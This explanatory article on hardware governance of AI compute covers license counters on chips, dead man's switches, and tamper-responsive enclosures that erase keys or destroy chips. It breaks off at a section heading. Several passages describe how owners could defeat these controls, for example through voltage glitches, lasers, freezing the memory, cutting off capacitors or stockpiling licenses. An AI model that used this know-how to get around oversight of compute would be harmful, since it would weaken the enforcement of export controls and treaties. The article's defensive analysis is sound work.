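# Remote disabling of AI chips as a self-enforcing sanction

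## What it means for a chip to punish tampering by itself

Remote disabling is a proposed way to enforce rules about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) through the computer chips it depends on. The rules could be export controls, a national licensing law or a treaty between rival states. Designers would build the chips to stop working, or to work far more slowly, when their owner tampers with them or when an outside body does not renew the owner's license to use them. Advocates hope this would create a self-enforcing sanction, a penalty that the chip carries out without a new decision by a government or court.

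Chips that disable themselves when tampered with are meant to address a familiar problem in arms control, which is that detecting a violation does not stop or punish it. Suppose a treaty limits what two states may do with their AI chips, and an inspector finds that somebody has altered the monitoring circuits of chips in a data center. The inspector has to report it, the treaty's governing body has to agree that the damage was deliberate and not a clumsy repair, and member governments have to choose a penalty and accept its consequences for themselves. The chips may keep running throughout, and a powerful owner may dispute the evidence or simply endure the penalty. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides international AI agreements into rules, an institution that settles disputes and penalizes violations, and technical mechanisms that verify and enforce compliance. A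 chip that disables itself shifts some of the work of penalizing violations from the institution to the technical mechanisms.

The main attraction of automatic punishment is certainty. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that automation "drastically increases the probability that penalties can be successfully applied". Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) have in mind, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, cases where ordinary deterrence fails because the offender is either indifferent to punishment, as a terrorist group might be, or a state strong enough to resist it.

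An owner who tampers with a chip usually attacks the part that would impose the penalty. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) therefore want the chip to disable itself permanently before the owner can get around the safeguard or extract its secret keys. Otherwise, the owner keeps a working chip and escapes the penalty.

### Two meanings of "self-enforcing"

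In economics and international relations, a self-enforcing agreement is one that each party keeps out of self-interest, because breaking it does not pay. Nobody needs to compel anyone. Petrie and colleagues apply this idea to a possible treaty on AI and use a simple game-theoretic model to find when it would hold. They conclude that the treaty would be stable if three conditions were met:

- the other parties detect a breach quickly enough that the state breaking the treaty has at most a 75% chance of winning the race that follows;
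- the parties put the risk of catastrophe from an uncoordinated race at 10% or more;
- no party thinks that winning would be much more than 1.5 times as good as keeping the existing balance of power.

As a rough calculation, suppose a state values the balance of power at 1, victory at 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe at 0. If it breaks the treaty, it has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe and, if it does, a 75% chance of winning. Breaking the treaty is then worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, barely more than the 1 it gets from keeping the treaty.

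Remote disabling is self-enforcing in a different, mechanical sense. The chip stops even if its owner has misjudged the risks or the other parties have lost the will to punish. A treaty could be stable without off switches in the chips if nobody gained by leaving it, but designers intend the switches for owners who would break the rules at the first opportunity.

Enforcement built into chips cannot fully replace self-interest as a reason to stay in an agreement. Petrie and colleagues point out that a state that can manufacture its own chips could gradually leave by producing chips without the mechanism.

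### The security features that a switch relies on

The proposals concern AI chips, a term Sastry and colleagues use for high-end, data-center-grade chips aimed at AI work. This excludes the chips in phones and most home computers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, or fewer than one in 400,000.

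A chip can penalize its owner only if the owner cannot reprogram it. The most important program to protect is the firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the chip, because an owner who could replace the firmware could delete any check in it.

The usual protection is a digital signature, which uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The signer uses a secret private key to sign a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the message since, but cannot sign messages with that key. In secure boot, the chip checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware each time it starts and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid.

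Secure boot leaves one gap, since an owner might load old firmware that has a valid signature but predates the license check. Rollback protection closes this gap by storing a minimum version number on the chip. That number can only go up, and the chip will not run anything older. Both features already exist on AI chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) found them in Nvidia's public documentation for the H100, a data-center processor, and concluded that a basic licensing scheme might need only a firmware update.

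A regulator also needs to know what a distant chip is running, and can find out through attestation. The chip gathers information about its identity and software and signs it with its own private key. The regulator then checks the signature against the public key that the manufacturer has on record for that chip.

All of this guards against changes to software. An owner with a laboratory can attack the hardware directly, which engineers address in two broad ways. Tamper-evident hardware keeps marks of interference that an inspector can find afterwards, while tamper-responsive hardware detects it as it happens and reacts automatically. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes reactions ranging from deleting ("zeroizing") sensitive information on the chip to permanent self-destruction.

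Tamper-evident hardware brings back the inspector's problem, because somebody must still act on a broken seal. Petrie and Aarne match it to covert cheats, whom it discourages because they have something to lose from discovery. It does little against an opponent who breaks the rules openly, so for that case they call for a tamper-responsive enclosure that permanently disables the chip.

Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that governance hardware should aim for the more modest standard of tamper-evident assurance, comparable to the verification work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, rather than absolute protection against tampering. That is a reasonable goal for a treaty whose members want to stay in good standing, but it gives up the automatic penalty, which would still affect an owner who no longer cares about being caught.

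### Two triggers and three outcomes

A lapsed license or a sensor that detects physical interference can trigger the penalty. Under offline licensing, a chip computes only while it holds an unexpired, digitally signed license. Each license permits a certain amount of computing, called the usage allowance, and the chip needs a new license once it has used that up. A license authority, which could be a single regulator or a group of governments, signs the licenses and can decline to renew them. When either trigger occurs, the chip slows down, halts reversibly, or destroys itself, depending on its design.

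| Trigger | Outcome | Who decides | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapsed license | Reduced performance | The license authority, by not renewing | Yes, with a new license |
| Lapsed license | Halt | The license authority, by not renewing | Yes, with a new license |
| Sensed tampering | Halt, because the chip discards its remaining allowance or erases its keys | Nobody at the time; the designers set the rule in advance | A new license replaces a lost allowance; erased keys are a loss unless someone can reload them |
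| Sensed tampering | Permanent destruction | Nobody at the time; the designers set the rule in advance | No |

Reduced performance is the mildest penalty. Ansari describes a design from RAND, an American research organization, in which a chip without a valid license drops to 1% of its normal computing performance. A partial penalty need not stop harmless work on the same machines altogether. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) cut a simulated chip's performance by up to 80% by restricting parts of its memory system.

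In a halt, the chip does no computing until a valid license arrives. The simplest cause is a lapsed license, but tampering can also trigger a halt. Petrie's 2024 design includes several meters that record how much the chip has been working, and if their readings disagree, the chip could discard the rest of its current license. The owner would then have to go back to the license authority and presumably explain the mismatch. If the chip destroys itself instead, a new license can't restore it. Petrie and colleagues mention blowing a large number of microscopic fuses on the chip as one way to do this.

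A lapsed license is the less automatic of the two triggers because it still involves human judgment. Petrie and colleagues class operating licenses among "discretionary enforcement mechanisms" for that reason. The authority can refuse a license to a particular owner for something no chip could detect, such as a breach of regulations elsewhere in the business. Petrie also notes that if a random inspection shows that chips have gone missing, the regulator can stop licensing those chips without having to find or seize them.

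Licensing changes the effect of a deadlock in the treaty body. If the body must vote to renew a license, deadlock stops the chips, whereas deadlock over a sanction leaves the offender unpunished. Whether this counts as "no fresh decision" depends on how the authority works in practice, since an office that routinely renews every license would have to deliberately decide to withhold one.

Engineers decide what counts as tampering when they set the sensor's thresholds, possibly years before the event. When the sensor detects tampering, the chip reacts without anyone reviewing the case. This makes the penalty hard to block through political pressure, but it also means nobody can catch a mistake in time.

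### Why an "off" signal does not work

Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is refusing to renew a time-limited license. The simplest switch would be a signed shutdown command from the authority, but they observe that the owner could block any such signal, since the owner controls everything that reaches the chip.

An owner can avoid a shutdown by unplugging a network cable, and better cryptography does not prevent this. A signature only stops the owner from forging or altering a message. Petrie (2025) argues in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that there is no dependable way to get an "off" message to chips that sit in unknown places, behind physical shielding and with no internet connection.

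The solution is a dead man's switch, which turns a device off when an expected approval fails to arrive, much as some trains brake when the driver lets go of a handle. An owner benefits from blocking a shutdown command, but if the chip needs a license to keep running, blocking the license makes it run out of allowance and halt. The owner can't write a substitute license because only the authority holds the private key.

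*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licenses that arrive on physical media, so the scheme would also cover air-gapped chips, which have no link to any outside network. The authority can stop a chip without knowing where it is.

Withholding a license takes effect only when the current allowance runs out, so a chip with a generous allowance can keep running long after its owner has broken the rules. A missing license has the same effect whatever the reason, so a broken communications link can also stop an honest owner's chips.

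The tamper response avoids the signalling problem because the sensor and the means of disabling the chip are both inside the protected enclosure. Petrie and colleagues would keep these parts self-contained and separate from the processor that checks the rules, so that nobody could set them off from a distance and only the license trigger would be remote.

### Origins and current state

The licensing idea comes mainly from two groups of researchers, one led by Onni Aarne and the other by Gabriel Kulp. Petrie credits them with proposing it before he produced his own more detailed firmware design. In their 2025 report, Petrie and colleagues developed David "davidad" Dalrymple's concept of combining a tamper-proof enclosure with a processor that monitors the AI chip.

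So far the field consists of proposals, simulations and prototypes of individual parts. Sastry and colleagues called hardware enforcement "highly speculative" in 2024. In April 2026 Ansari still classed built-in hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", a category for technically plausible ideas that lack working prototypes. Related products exist outside AI. Intel sells licenses that unlock extra functions on some of its chips, and some commercial security modules erase their keys when they detect an intrusion. Nvidia says in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

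Treaty drafters have only partly adopted the idea. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that four included kill switches, three included firmware-based offline licensing, and seven included on-site inspectors.

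## How a chip stops when its license is not renewed

The simplest way to make a chip depend on a license is to give it a counter. A valid license adds to the counter, computing subtracts from it, and the chip stops when the counter reaches zero.

James Petrie has published two detailed designs of this kind. The 2024 design works entirely in firmware, so a chipmaker could add it quickly, perhaps even to chips already sold. The 2025 design builds thousands of small switches into the chip itself, which would take years longer but be much harder to defeat.

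### The firmware design, step by step

A license in the 2024 design is a small file containing the number of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock) it permits, the identity number of the one chip it is for, and its own serial number. The regulator signs the file with a private key. The matching public key is part of the firmware, so the chipmaker's signature on the firmware also protects the key from alteration.

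Clock cycles are a crude measure because they show how long a chip has been working but not what it was doing, though they are good enough for a switch that only has to turn chips on or off. Petrie chose them because time in use is easy to regulate and every AI chip can count its own cycles. Other proposals measure the work more directly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would set the allowance in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic of AI training. O'Gara and colleagues list further candidates, including energy use, transfers to memory and traffic between chips. A limit on traffic between chips would mostly affect work spread over many chips and barely affect a researcher who uses one.

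When the chip starts, secure boot confirms that the firmware is genuine. The firmware then does the following:

1. It looks in the chip's permanent memory for a license and tests it. The chip's identity number must match the one in the license, the serial number must be higher than that of any license used before, the allowance must be a reasonable figure (not negative, for example), and the regulator's signature must be valid.
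2. If no license passes, the chip sends an error message requesting one and does no computing until a valid license arrives.
3. If a license passes, the firmware records its serial number as used and adds the permitted cycles to the counter.
4. The chip works normally while the counter runs down. At zero it halts, and the firmware returns to step 1.

The chip could store several licenses and move from one to the next without a pause, so an owner in good standing need not notice the renewals. A thief could use the chip only until the stored licenses ran out.

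Petrie would not let chipmakers decide who gets a license, because they might approve a doubtful customer to avoid bad publicity. Chipmakers could still deliver the signed files from their existing servers. The owner of a data center with no internet connection could collect the chips' identity numbers and apply through a web portal or by email.

### What each check prevents

The identity number stops an owner from buying one license and copying it to thousands of chips. This works only if the owner can read the number but not change it. If a chip left the factory without one, the firmware could generate a random number and store it in protected memory.

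The serial number stops an owner from using the same license twice only if the owner can't alter the chip's record of past licenses. Ordinary flash memory is easy to rewrite. Signing the record doesn't solve the problem, because the owner could copy the memory before using a license and then restore the old record, whose signature would still be genuine. The chip therefore needs memory that can change in only one direction. Many chips already have eFuses, microscopic links that a chip can alter once and never restore. Rollback protection relies on the same kind of memory.

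To keep old firmware out, someone must install the new version on each chip and also raise the chip's minimum version number. Petrie wants the chip to prove by attestation that this has happened. If the chipmaker signs a release that contains a flaw, an owner can keep exploiting the flaw on a chip until someone raises its minimum version past that release.

The chip discards its license if its redundant meters disagree, which guards against an owner who tampers with the wiring that carries the cycle count. Ansari has doubts about using the performance counters on today's chips as meters, because they are meant for debugging and firmware can reach them. They would be the easiest kind of meter for a hostile owner to attack.

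The firmware must also compare the count with the allowance often enough to catch the moment when the allowance runs out. An owner might find a way to run the chip without the comparison, so Petrie suggests tying it to essential operations that the chip performs constantly. Petrie gives the least attention to the final step, the halt, accepting that an attacker might disable it and saying only that the defense will depend on how the chipmaker builds it. This is a serious gap, because the other checks are useless if the chip keeps running after the allowance runs out.

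### How long a refusal takes to work

The length of a license determines how quickly the sanction takes effect. Petrie's example license permits 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. A chip running at 1.7 gigahertz, or 1.7 billion cycles per second, uses them up in about 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days. If the authority discovers a violation just after renewing the license, the chip can run for almost another week.

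A large owner could still train a large model in the week after the authority decides to stop its chips. An H100 performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second of the kind used in AI training, so 100,000 of them running at 40% of that rate for 6.8 days would perform about 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Ansari notes that the European Union's AI Act presumes "high impact capabilities" in general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

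Stockpiling licenses lengthens the delay. The licenses limit cycles and carry no expiry date, so an owner could leave some chips idle, keep collecting their licenses, and use those licenses after the authority stops issuing more. Ten saved licenses would add 68 days. An expiry date would help only if the chip had a clock that the owner could not turn back. Petrie proposes making the owner show, by attestation, that a chip has used its earlier licenses before it gets new ones. If the authority allows one license in use and one in reserve, the delay is at most two license periods, or just under 14 days in this example.

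The firmware design may not have enough memory for very short licenses. If the chip marks each used license by permanently setting one bit, it can accept only as many licenses as it has spare bits. Petrie guesses that existing chips might have tens or hundreds. With 100 bits to cover five years, or 1,826 days, each license must last at least 18 days.

| License length at 1.7 GHz | Cycles per license | Licenses needed for five years | Longest delay with one in reserve |
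|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 1,826 | 2 days |
| 6.8 days | 10<sup>15</sup> | 269 | 14 days |
| 18.3 days | 2.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 100 | 37 days |
| 30 days | 4.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 61 | 60 days |

Even the 18-day figure is optimistic, because a chip in this design loses the unused part of its license whenever it powers off. A chip that is restarted once a month needs two 18-day licenses every month, so it uses up its 100 bits in 50 months. After that it cannot record another license, even though its owner has done nothing wrong. Keeping the unused part of a license through a restart would require memory that the chip can rewrite but the owner cannot.

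Petrie also describes a version that needs no such record. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing a random number. The owner passes the request to the regulator, which signs a license valid only for that request. The regulator can then make licenses as short as it likes. But the owner has to contact the regulator after every restart, and an outage of the license service would stop honest owners' chips sooner.

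An authority with access to the building can stop the chips faster by cutting the power. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown of a monitored facility, with the power cut from a single point, as the reliable last resort. They value licensing partly because it would reduce inspectors' day-to-day involvement. Licensing matters most for chips that inspectors cannot reach, where a delay of a week or two before they stop may be the best available.

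### Thousands of switches in one chip

In the firmware design, an attacker who disables the halt gets a fully working chip. Petrie's 2025 design removes this single point of failure by spreading thousands of "security blocks" across the chip. Each block is a dead man's switch with its own counter, and each controls a small function that the chip needs in order to compute correctly.

Every block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. It generates a nonce, a number used once, from a small circuit that produces random bits. Other parts of the chip collect the nonces from all the blocks, and the owner sends them to the license authority. The authority signs a license for each nonce and returns it. Each block checks the signature on its license and adds to its allowance. It then subtracts one for every operation it carries out and stops working when the allowance reaches zero.

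Nothing outside the block has to be trustworthy. The owner carries the messages in both directions but cannot forge a license without the private key, and an old license fails because it was issued for an old nonce. Accidental repeats of a nonce are not a practical concern. If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks, and every block used two licenses a day for five years, the authority would sign about 36 trillion licenses. The chance that a new 128-bit nonce would match any of the nonces in those licenses is about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>.

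The block's normal function can be very simple. In Petrie's example, it routes packets of data inside the chip, sending a packet left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. When the block stops, data no longer arrives where it should and the chip's results become useless. Petrie would place the transistors that route packets right beside those that check the license, so that anyone trying to remove the check risks breaking the routing too. Auditors would have to examine the chip's layout to make sure that every data route passes through several blocks, because an attacker could otherwise send data along a route that has none.

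The blocks take up little room. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs fewer than 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator can add as few as 70 transistors. Petrie therefore estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million, about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

Petrie mainly considers a secret, non-state project with about $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips without being noticed. Resisting a state that attacks the chips openly is a more ambitious goal for the design. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on each chip without damaging the functions they control, and repeat this on thousands of chips, whereas attackers of computer systems normally need to find only one hole.

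This argument holds for attacks that deal with one block at a time. It fails if all the blocks share a flaw, and a quantum computer able to break the signature scheme would defeat 10,000 identical blocks as easily as one. Petrie would therefore mix several types of block on each chip:

- Some would build their nonces from a counter stored in antifuses, in case the random number generators turned out to be predictable. About 2,000 antifuse bits per block would be enough for daily licenses over five years.
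- Some would share a secret key with the authority and use a different kind of encryption, which does not depend on public-key cryptography.
- Some would use no cryptography at all. Each would hold 10,000 secret bits that the authority also knows, and a valid license would have to reproduce 50 of them, chosen at random.

Each license for the last type of block reveals part of the block's secret. After 100 licenses, an owner who had kept them all would know up to 5,000 of the 10,000 bits. About half of the 50 bits in the next request would still be unknown, leaving about 2<sup>25</sup> (34 million) possible answers. If the block allows only one attempt per second, trying them all takes about a year. To make the secret last for five years, Petrie gives these blocks monthly licenses. The monthly licenses would not delay the effect of an ordinary refusal, because the chip would already be faulty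 once the blocks with daily licenses had stopped.

Nonces also limit stockpiling, since an owner cannot store a license for a nonce that the chip has not yet produced. But a block's allowance falls only when the block does work, so an owner could still build up allowance by leaving the chip on and idle while adding new licenses. Designers could prevent this by capping how much allowance a block can hold.

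Operators of air-gapped data centers may object to sending the nonces out, even though the amount of data is small. Random numbers look just like encrypted data, so someone could easily hide stolen secrets among them. Petrie estimates that sending the nonces requires about 10 kilobytes of output, though 10,000 nonces of 128 bits would come to 160 kilobytes per chip.

Renewing licenses daily for 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would require a billion signatures a day, or about 11,600 every second. Computers would have to sign the licenses automatically, and officials would decide only which chips qualify.

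According to Ansari, a weakness of spreading the blocks out is that no single tamper-proof boundary protects them and each one is physically exposed. The enclosed design by Petrie and colleagues, called FlexHEG (for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee"), lets engineers concentrate on hardening one enclosure, but all of its protection then depends on that enclosure.

### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

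O'Gara and colleagues use the term "throttling actions" for whatever a chip does when it has no valid license. These actions can restrict one capability, such as memory transfers, without affecting the others.

How much the restriction limits an owner depends on how many chips it has. In the RAND scheme, where an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance, a company with 100,000 chips would be left with the equivalent of 1,000. The 80% cut that Ma and Forzani's group achieved in simulation would leave it with the equivalent of 20,000, which is still a large cluster. Partial slowing does less harm to honest owners whose licenses are late, but it is a weak sanction against an owner with a very large number of chips unless the cut is deep.

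Petrie and colleagues propose limiting what an unlicensed chip may do, instead of how fast it runs. The chip could fall back on a "baseline ruleset", a list of uses that nobody can take away. They compare it to a bill of rights, because it limits the power of whoever issues the licenses. The list could include any work on a group of chips too small to be dangerous, as long as the group's outside connections are too slow for it to join a larger cluster. It could also include programs that authorities have signed as safe, such as a specific AI model with its safeguards in place or a commonly used scientific simulation.

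If the authorities signed most popular models, most chips that run finished AI systems might never need a license. Only owners who wanted to develop new models or do other general computing would have to apply. Late or wrongly refused licenses would then do much less harm overall, and the authorities would be less tempted to renew every license without review.

Permanent rights make mistakes hard to correct. Petrie and colleagues point out that nobody could reliably force owners to update the baseline rules, so an error in them could remain for the life of the chip. An authority might also approve a model and learn years later that it was dangerous. The baseline would have to be short and very carefully written, and the chip would need a dependable way to detect the size of its cluster.

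In the same design, the monitoring processor could also block the chip unless the owner installs a firmware update at regular intervals, for example every three months. This would keep security fixes and rules current, but it would be slow as a sanction. The authority could shorten the interval when it expected trouble, but an owner who had just updated could put off the change until the current interval ended.

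### Licenses that businesses already use

Nvidia already slows down some customers' computing when they lack a license. The license covers a product that lets virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a shared server, use Nvidia's chips. According to Nvidia's *Licensing*, a virtual machine that starts without a license has full capability for 20 minutes, then its computing performance drops to an idle level. A licensed machine that loses contact with the license server also slows down after a grace period. Full performance returns as soon as the machine obtains a valid license.

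An older version of the software applied the penalty in stages, degrading programs that used CUDA, Nvidia's system for general computing on graphics chips, after 20 minutes and stopping CUDA after 24 hours. Customers can also run a license server inside their own data center without connecting it to Nvidia's licensing website. Nvidia explains that these customers download licenses from the website and upload them to the server by hand. The owner of air-gapped AI chips would have to do much the same.

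These products show that handling renewals, grace periods and offline delivery is routine. They show little about security, because Nvidia enforces these licenses in software and its customers are businesses that want to keep their contracts, not smugglers.

Intel On Demand is a closer comparison because it controlled functions in the processor itself. Intel offered it on the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon server processors, either as a one-time license that unlocked a feature or as a metered service that charged customers for what they used. O'Gara and colleagues cite it as a licensing system already in commercial use, and Ansari reports that RAND's researchers compared their own scheme to it.

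Intel has apparently dropped its pay-as-you-go chip licensing. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that the public repository for the program's software was archived in November 2025 and that Intel removed most of the documents about the program from its website. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* adds that the feature is missing from the Xeon 6 generation. Customers had complained about paying extra for circuits already inside the processors they had bought, even though the processors worked without a license and only some accelerators stayed locked. Buyers of AI chips that stop working altogether would have more to complain about, so chipmakers would probably adopt the idea only if the law required it or if it gave them access to a new market.

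### How soon chips could have it

In 2024 Petrie estimated that a firmware-only demonstration would take about three months and a more robust version about six months. In the best case, chipmakers could put the firmware on new and existing chips within 12 months, and a hardware version could follow in two to four years. Petrie thought the firmware would probably be simpler than the restrictions on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because those had to distinguish one type of work from another. The firmware and hardware versions could use identical licenses, so regulators could keep the same application process when the hardware improved.

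The hard part of the 12-month plan is persuading owners of chips already sold to install firmware that can shut them down. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law if possible. Otherwise, the US government could make the update a condition of easier approval for future purchases, and chipmakers could make it a condition of the warranty. Those incentives would work on large, legitimate companies, but an owner of smuggled chips has no approval or warranty to lose and would keep the old firmware.

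A 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends improving the hardware gradually. Chips would first become tamper-evident, which may be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally, and later generations would move toward full tamper-proofing. Petrie and Aarne argue that FlexHEG would be most useful if it could be deployed by 2027.

Estimates for custom hardware make that date look unrealistic for all but early versions. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip governance mechanisms, and that the new chips would then take another four years to become widespread. If development began in January 2027, the mechanisms would come into wide use sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

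Compact signature circuits, on-chip random number generators, secure boot and rollback protection already exist. Petrie estimated that a firmware version of the complete switch would take three months, but when Ansari reviewed the field nearly two years later, the complete switch still had no working prototype. The most recent sign of progress is in location tracking, a different function. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him they could build the tracking proposed in the Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling. Tracking could help an authority decide whose licenses to refuse, but a refusal would stop a chip only if the chip also checked for a license.

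## How a chip disables itself when it senses tampering

An owner who cannot renew a license may try to open the chip and remove the license check. A tamper-responsive enclosure is meant to disable the chip before the owner can do this. Engineers have used such enclosures for decades to protect small processors that hold secret keys, and the proposals for AI chips build on that experience.

The best working precedent is the IBM 4769, a server card with a sealed module for tasks such as creating digital signatures and processing payments. In *Certificate #4079*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology rated the module at Level 4 overall, the top level of the federal standard for such devices. The certificate has since expired and moved to a historical list. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices with the top rating, all sold by IBM or Private Machines.

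### From the first cut to the alarm

If an owner's engineers drill into the module, the drill first hits a mesh of fine conductors that surrounds the electronics. Tamper circuits monitor this mesh continuously. Cutting a conductor breaks the circuit, and pushing two together creates a short. Either one triggers the tamper response, according to the module's security policy (IBM, 2021).

Other enclosures could measure subtler changes. Petrie and Aarne describe tracking the mesh's resistance or its capacitance (how much charge it holds at a given voltage), both of which shift when a tool disturbs the pattern of conductors. Another option is to send radio signals through the inside of the enclosure and watch for changes in how they arrive, because a foreign object alters their path. The radio tests Petrie and Aarne cite used only metal probes, so it is unclear how well the method would detect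 other materials.

Some attacks leave the mesh intact. An attacker who disturbs the supply voltage at the exact moment a chip checks a firmware signature may get it to accept unauthorized firmware. A well-aimed laser can cause similar faults. Freezing the chip gives an attacker more time to read the keys, because cold memory keeps its contents longer after losing power. The enclosure therefore also needs sensors for voltage, laser light, radiation, temperature and sudden changes in temperature.

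To decide whether to raise the alarm, the tamper circuits compare each reading with limits that the designers have fixed. The 4769 has a mild response and a severe one:

| Reading | Mild response: the module stays in reset until the reading is normal | Severe response: the module erases its keys and never works again |
|---|---|---|
| Mesh | None | Any break or short circuit |
| Temperature | Below 0°C or above 83°C | Below −38°C or above 90°C |
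| 5-volt supply | Below 4.76 V or above 5.89 V | Above 6.28 V |
| 3.3-volt supply | None | Above 4.2 V |
| Battery | None | Below 2.4 V or above 4.2 V |

The two levels of response let the module tolerate a temporary rise in temperature or an unsteady power supply without losing its keys. IBM (2021) warns in the installation manual that accidents as well as attacks can trigger the severe response.

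A single controller that evaluates every sensor reading is an obvious target for attackers. Petrie and Aarne suggest spreading sensors through the enclosure and letting each one trigger the response independently, so that an attacker would have to disable all of them. However, any one sensor could then also trigger the response by mistake.

### Finishing before the attacker does

Once the engineers have drilled through the mesh, they can try to stop the circuit that disables the chip by cutting its wires or power before it acts.

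The layout gives the defense time to respond, because a tool has to disturb the mesh before it can reach anything behind it. A drill advancing one millimeter per second takes five seconds to travel five millimeters, while the 4769 erases its most valuable secrets in less than a millisecond. The margin is much smaller against faster attacks, such as a laser or a voltage disturbance.

Even data that is erased quickly can leave traces. IBM (2012), describing the 4769's predecessor, the 4765, explains that a memory cell that stores the same value for years can undergo lasting physical changes, from which an attacker might recover the value. The 4765 prevents this by regularly flipping every bit in its key memory. When it senses tampering, it wipes that memory within microseconds. Its other memory chips lose their contents more slowly, but that matters less because the data on them is encrypted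 and the keys have already been erased.

The engineers' easiest move would be to unplug the chip before they start, since the sensors can't detect anything without power. The 4769 therefore has its own batteries, which power the sensors and the key memory while the card is in a box or on a truck. Removing the batteries doesn't help the engineers either, because the keys are erased when the memory loses power. In this respect the batteries work like the dead man's switch in a licensing scheme.

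When someone pulls a 4765 card out of its slot, the module itself only records a warning, though its software can respond by erasing data.

Physical destruction is harder to guarantee than memory erasure on an unplugged chip. Battery-backed memory loses its contents when the power runs out, but burning out a circuit takes a burst of energy from a source the attacker has not already cut. A destructive enclosure would need an energy reserve inside it and would have to fire before that reserve ran too low. If nobody replaced the battery of a chip in storage, the chip would eventually have to destroy itself or become defenseless.

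Petrie and Aarne allow for a battery either inside or outside the enclosure. IBM uses replaceable coin cells outside the sealed part of its module, and the manual explains how to change them without losing the keys. A battery inside the enclosure would be harder to attack, but nobody could replace it without opening the enclosure, so the chip would last no longer than the battery.

### Four ways to disable a chip

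The 4769 disables itself by erasing data. It leaves the factory with a device key, which it uses to prove that it is genuine, and its startup program cannot finish without its stored secrets. According to IBM's manual, a module that has lost this key is permanently inoperable. This permanence is partly a design choice. IBM's earlier cards could work again after tampering, though without their old secrets, but IBM removed that feature from the 4765 to simplify the design.

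The 4765's circuits can still run code after a tamper event, however. It switches to a dormant set of test programs that help IBM find out what happened. This is harmless in a security module, which a thief wants for its keys, but an AI chip is valuable for its computing circuits, and erasing keys doesn't damage those. The penalty works only if the designers make the chip unable to compute without the erased data.

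Petrie and colleagues suggest a makeshift version for early systems. If a server's sensors detected unauthorized access, the server would wipe its memory and its boot ROM, which holds the code it needs to start. This would stop a thief who had no copy of the code, but an owner with a copy and the tools to write it back could presumably revive the hardware.

For permanent disablement, Petrie and Aarne list three methods that damage the chip:

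- **Capacitors.** Large capacitors charge up during normal operation. When the alarm sounds, they discharge into critical parts of the chip at a voltage high enough to ruin them.
- **Antifuses.** An antifuse is a tiny connection that starts open and that a high voltage closes for good. Designers would scatter thousands or millions of them through the chip and make it work only while they are in a particular pattern. The alarm closes large numbers of them and so destroys the pattern.
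- **Nanothermite.** This is a material that releases intense heat very quickly. A small electrical pulse would ignite a layer of it on the chip's surface and burn the circuits underneath. Petrie and Aarne call this option more experimental.

| Method | Can engineers add it to existing chips? | Can anyone undo it? | What could an attacker salvage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing keys or boot code | Partly, with sensors that trigger a wipe | Yes, anyone who can restore the lost data | The whole chip in working order |
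| Capacitors | Yes, with added circuits and no change to the main chip | No | Memory and other parts that the surge missed |
| Antifuses | No, they must be part of the chip's design | No | Memory and other parts outside the chip |
| Nanothermite | Unclear; someone would have to apply the layer to a finished chip | No | Parts that the heat did not reach |

Capacitors are the most practical choice for existing chips, but they sit beside the chip, so an attacker who disconnects them in time saves the whole chip. Antifuses are harder to isolate because they run through the circuits the attacker wants to keep. But they need a high voltage, and if a design supplied it from one place, the attacker would have only one connection to cut. Petrie and Aarne report no tests of any of these methods on an AI accelerator, and how much damage each would do is an engineering guess.

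Another weakness of any enclosure added after manufacture is that someone could divert the chips before it goes on. Petrie and Aarne also expect added hardware to be easier to detach from the chip than hardware inside it.

Commercial demand will probably favor erasing data over destroying chips. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for comprehensive tamper protection on the accelerators that handle a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because data has to be unencrypted while a chip computes with it. The standard leaves the mechanisms open and mentions erasing sensitive data as one possible response. A company guarding its own models wants the data erased but has no reason to want its hardware destroyed. It might pay for the sensors and batteries, but a government or treaty body that wanted the chips destroyed would have to require that separately.

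### Keys made from the enclosure itself

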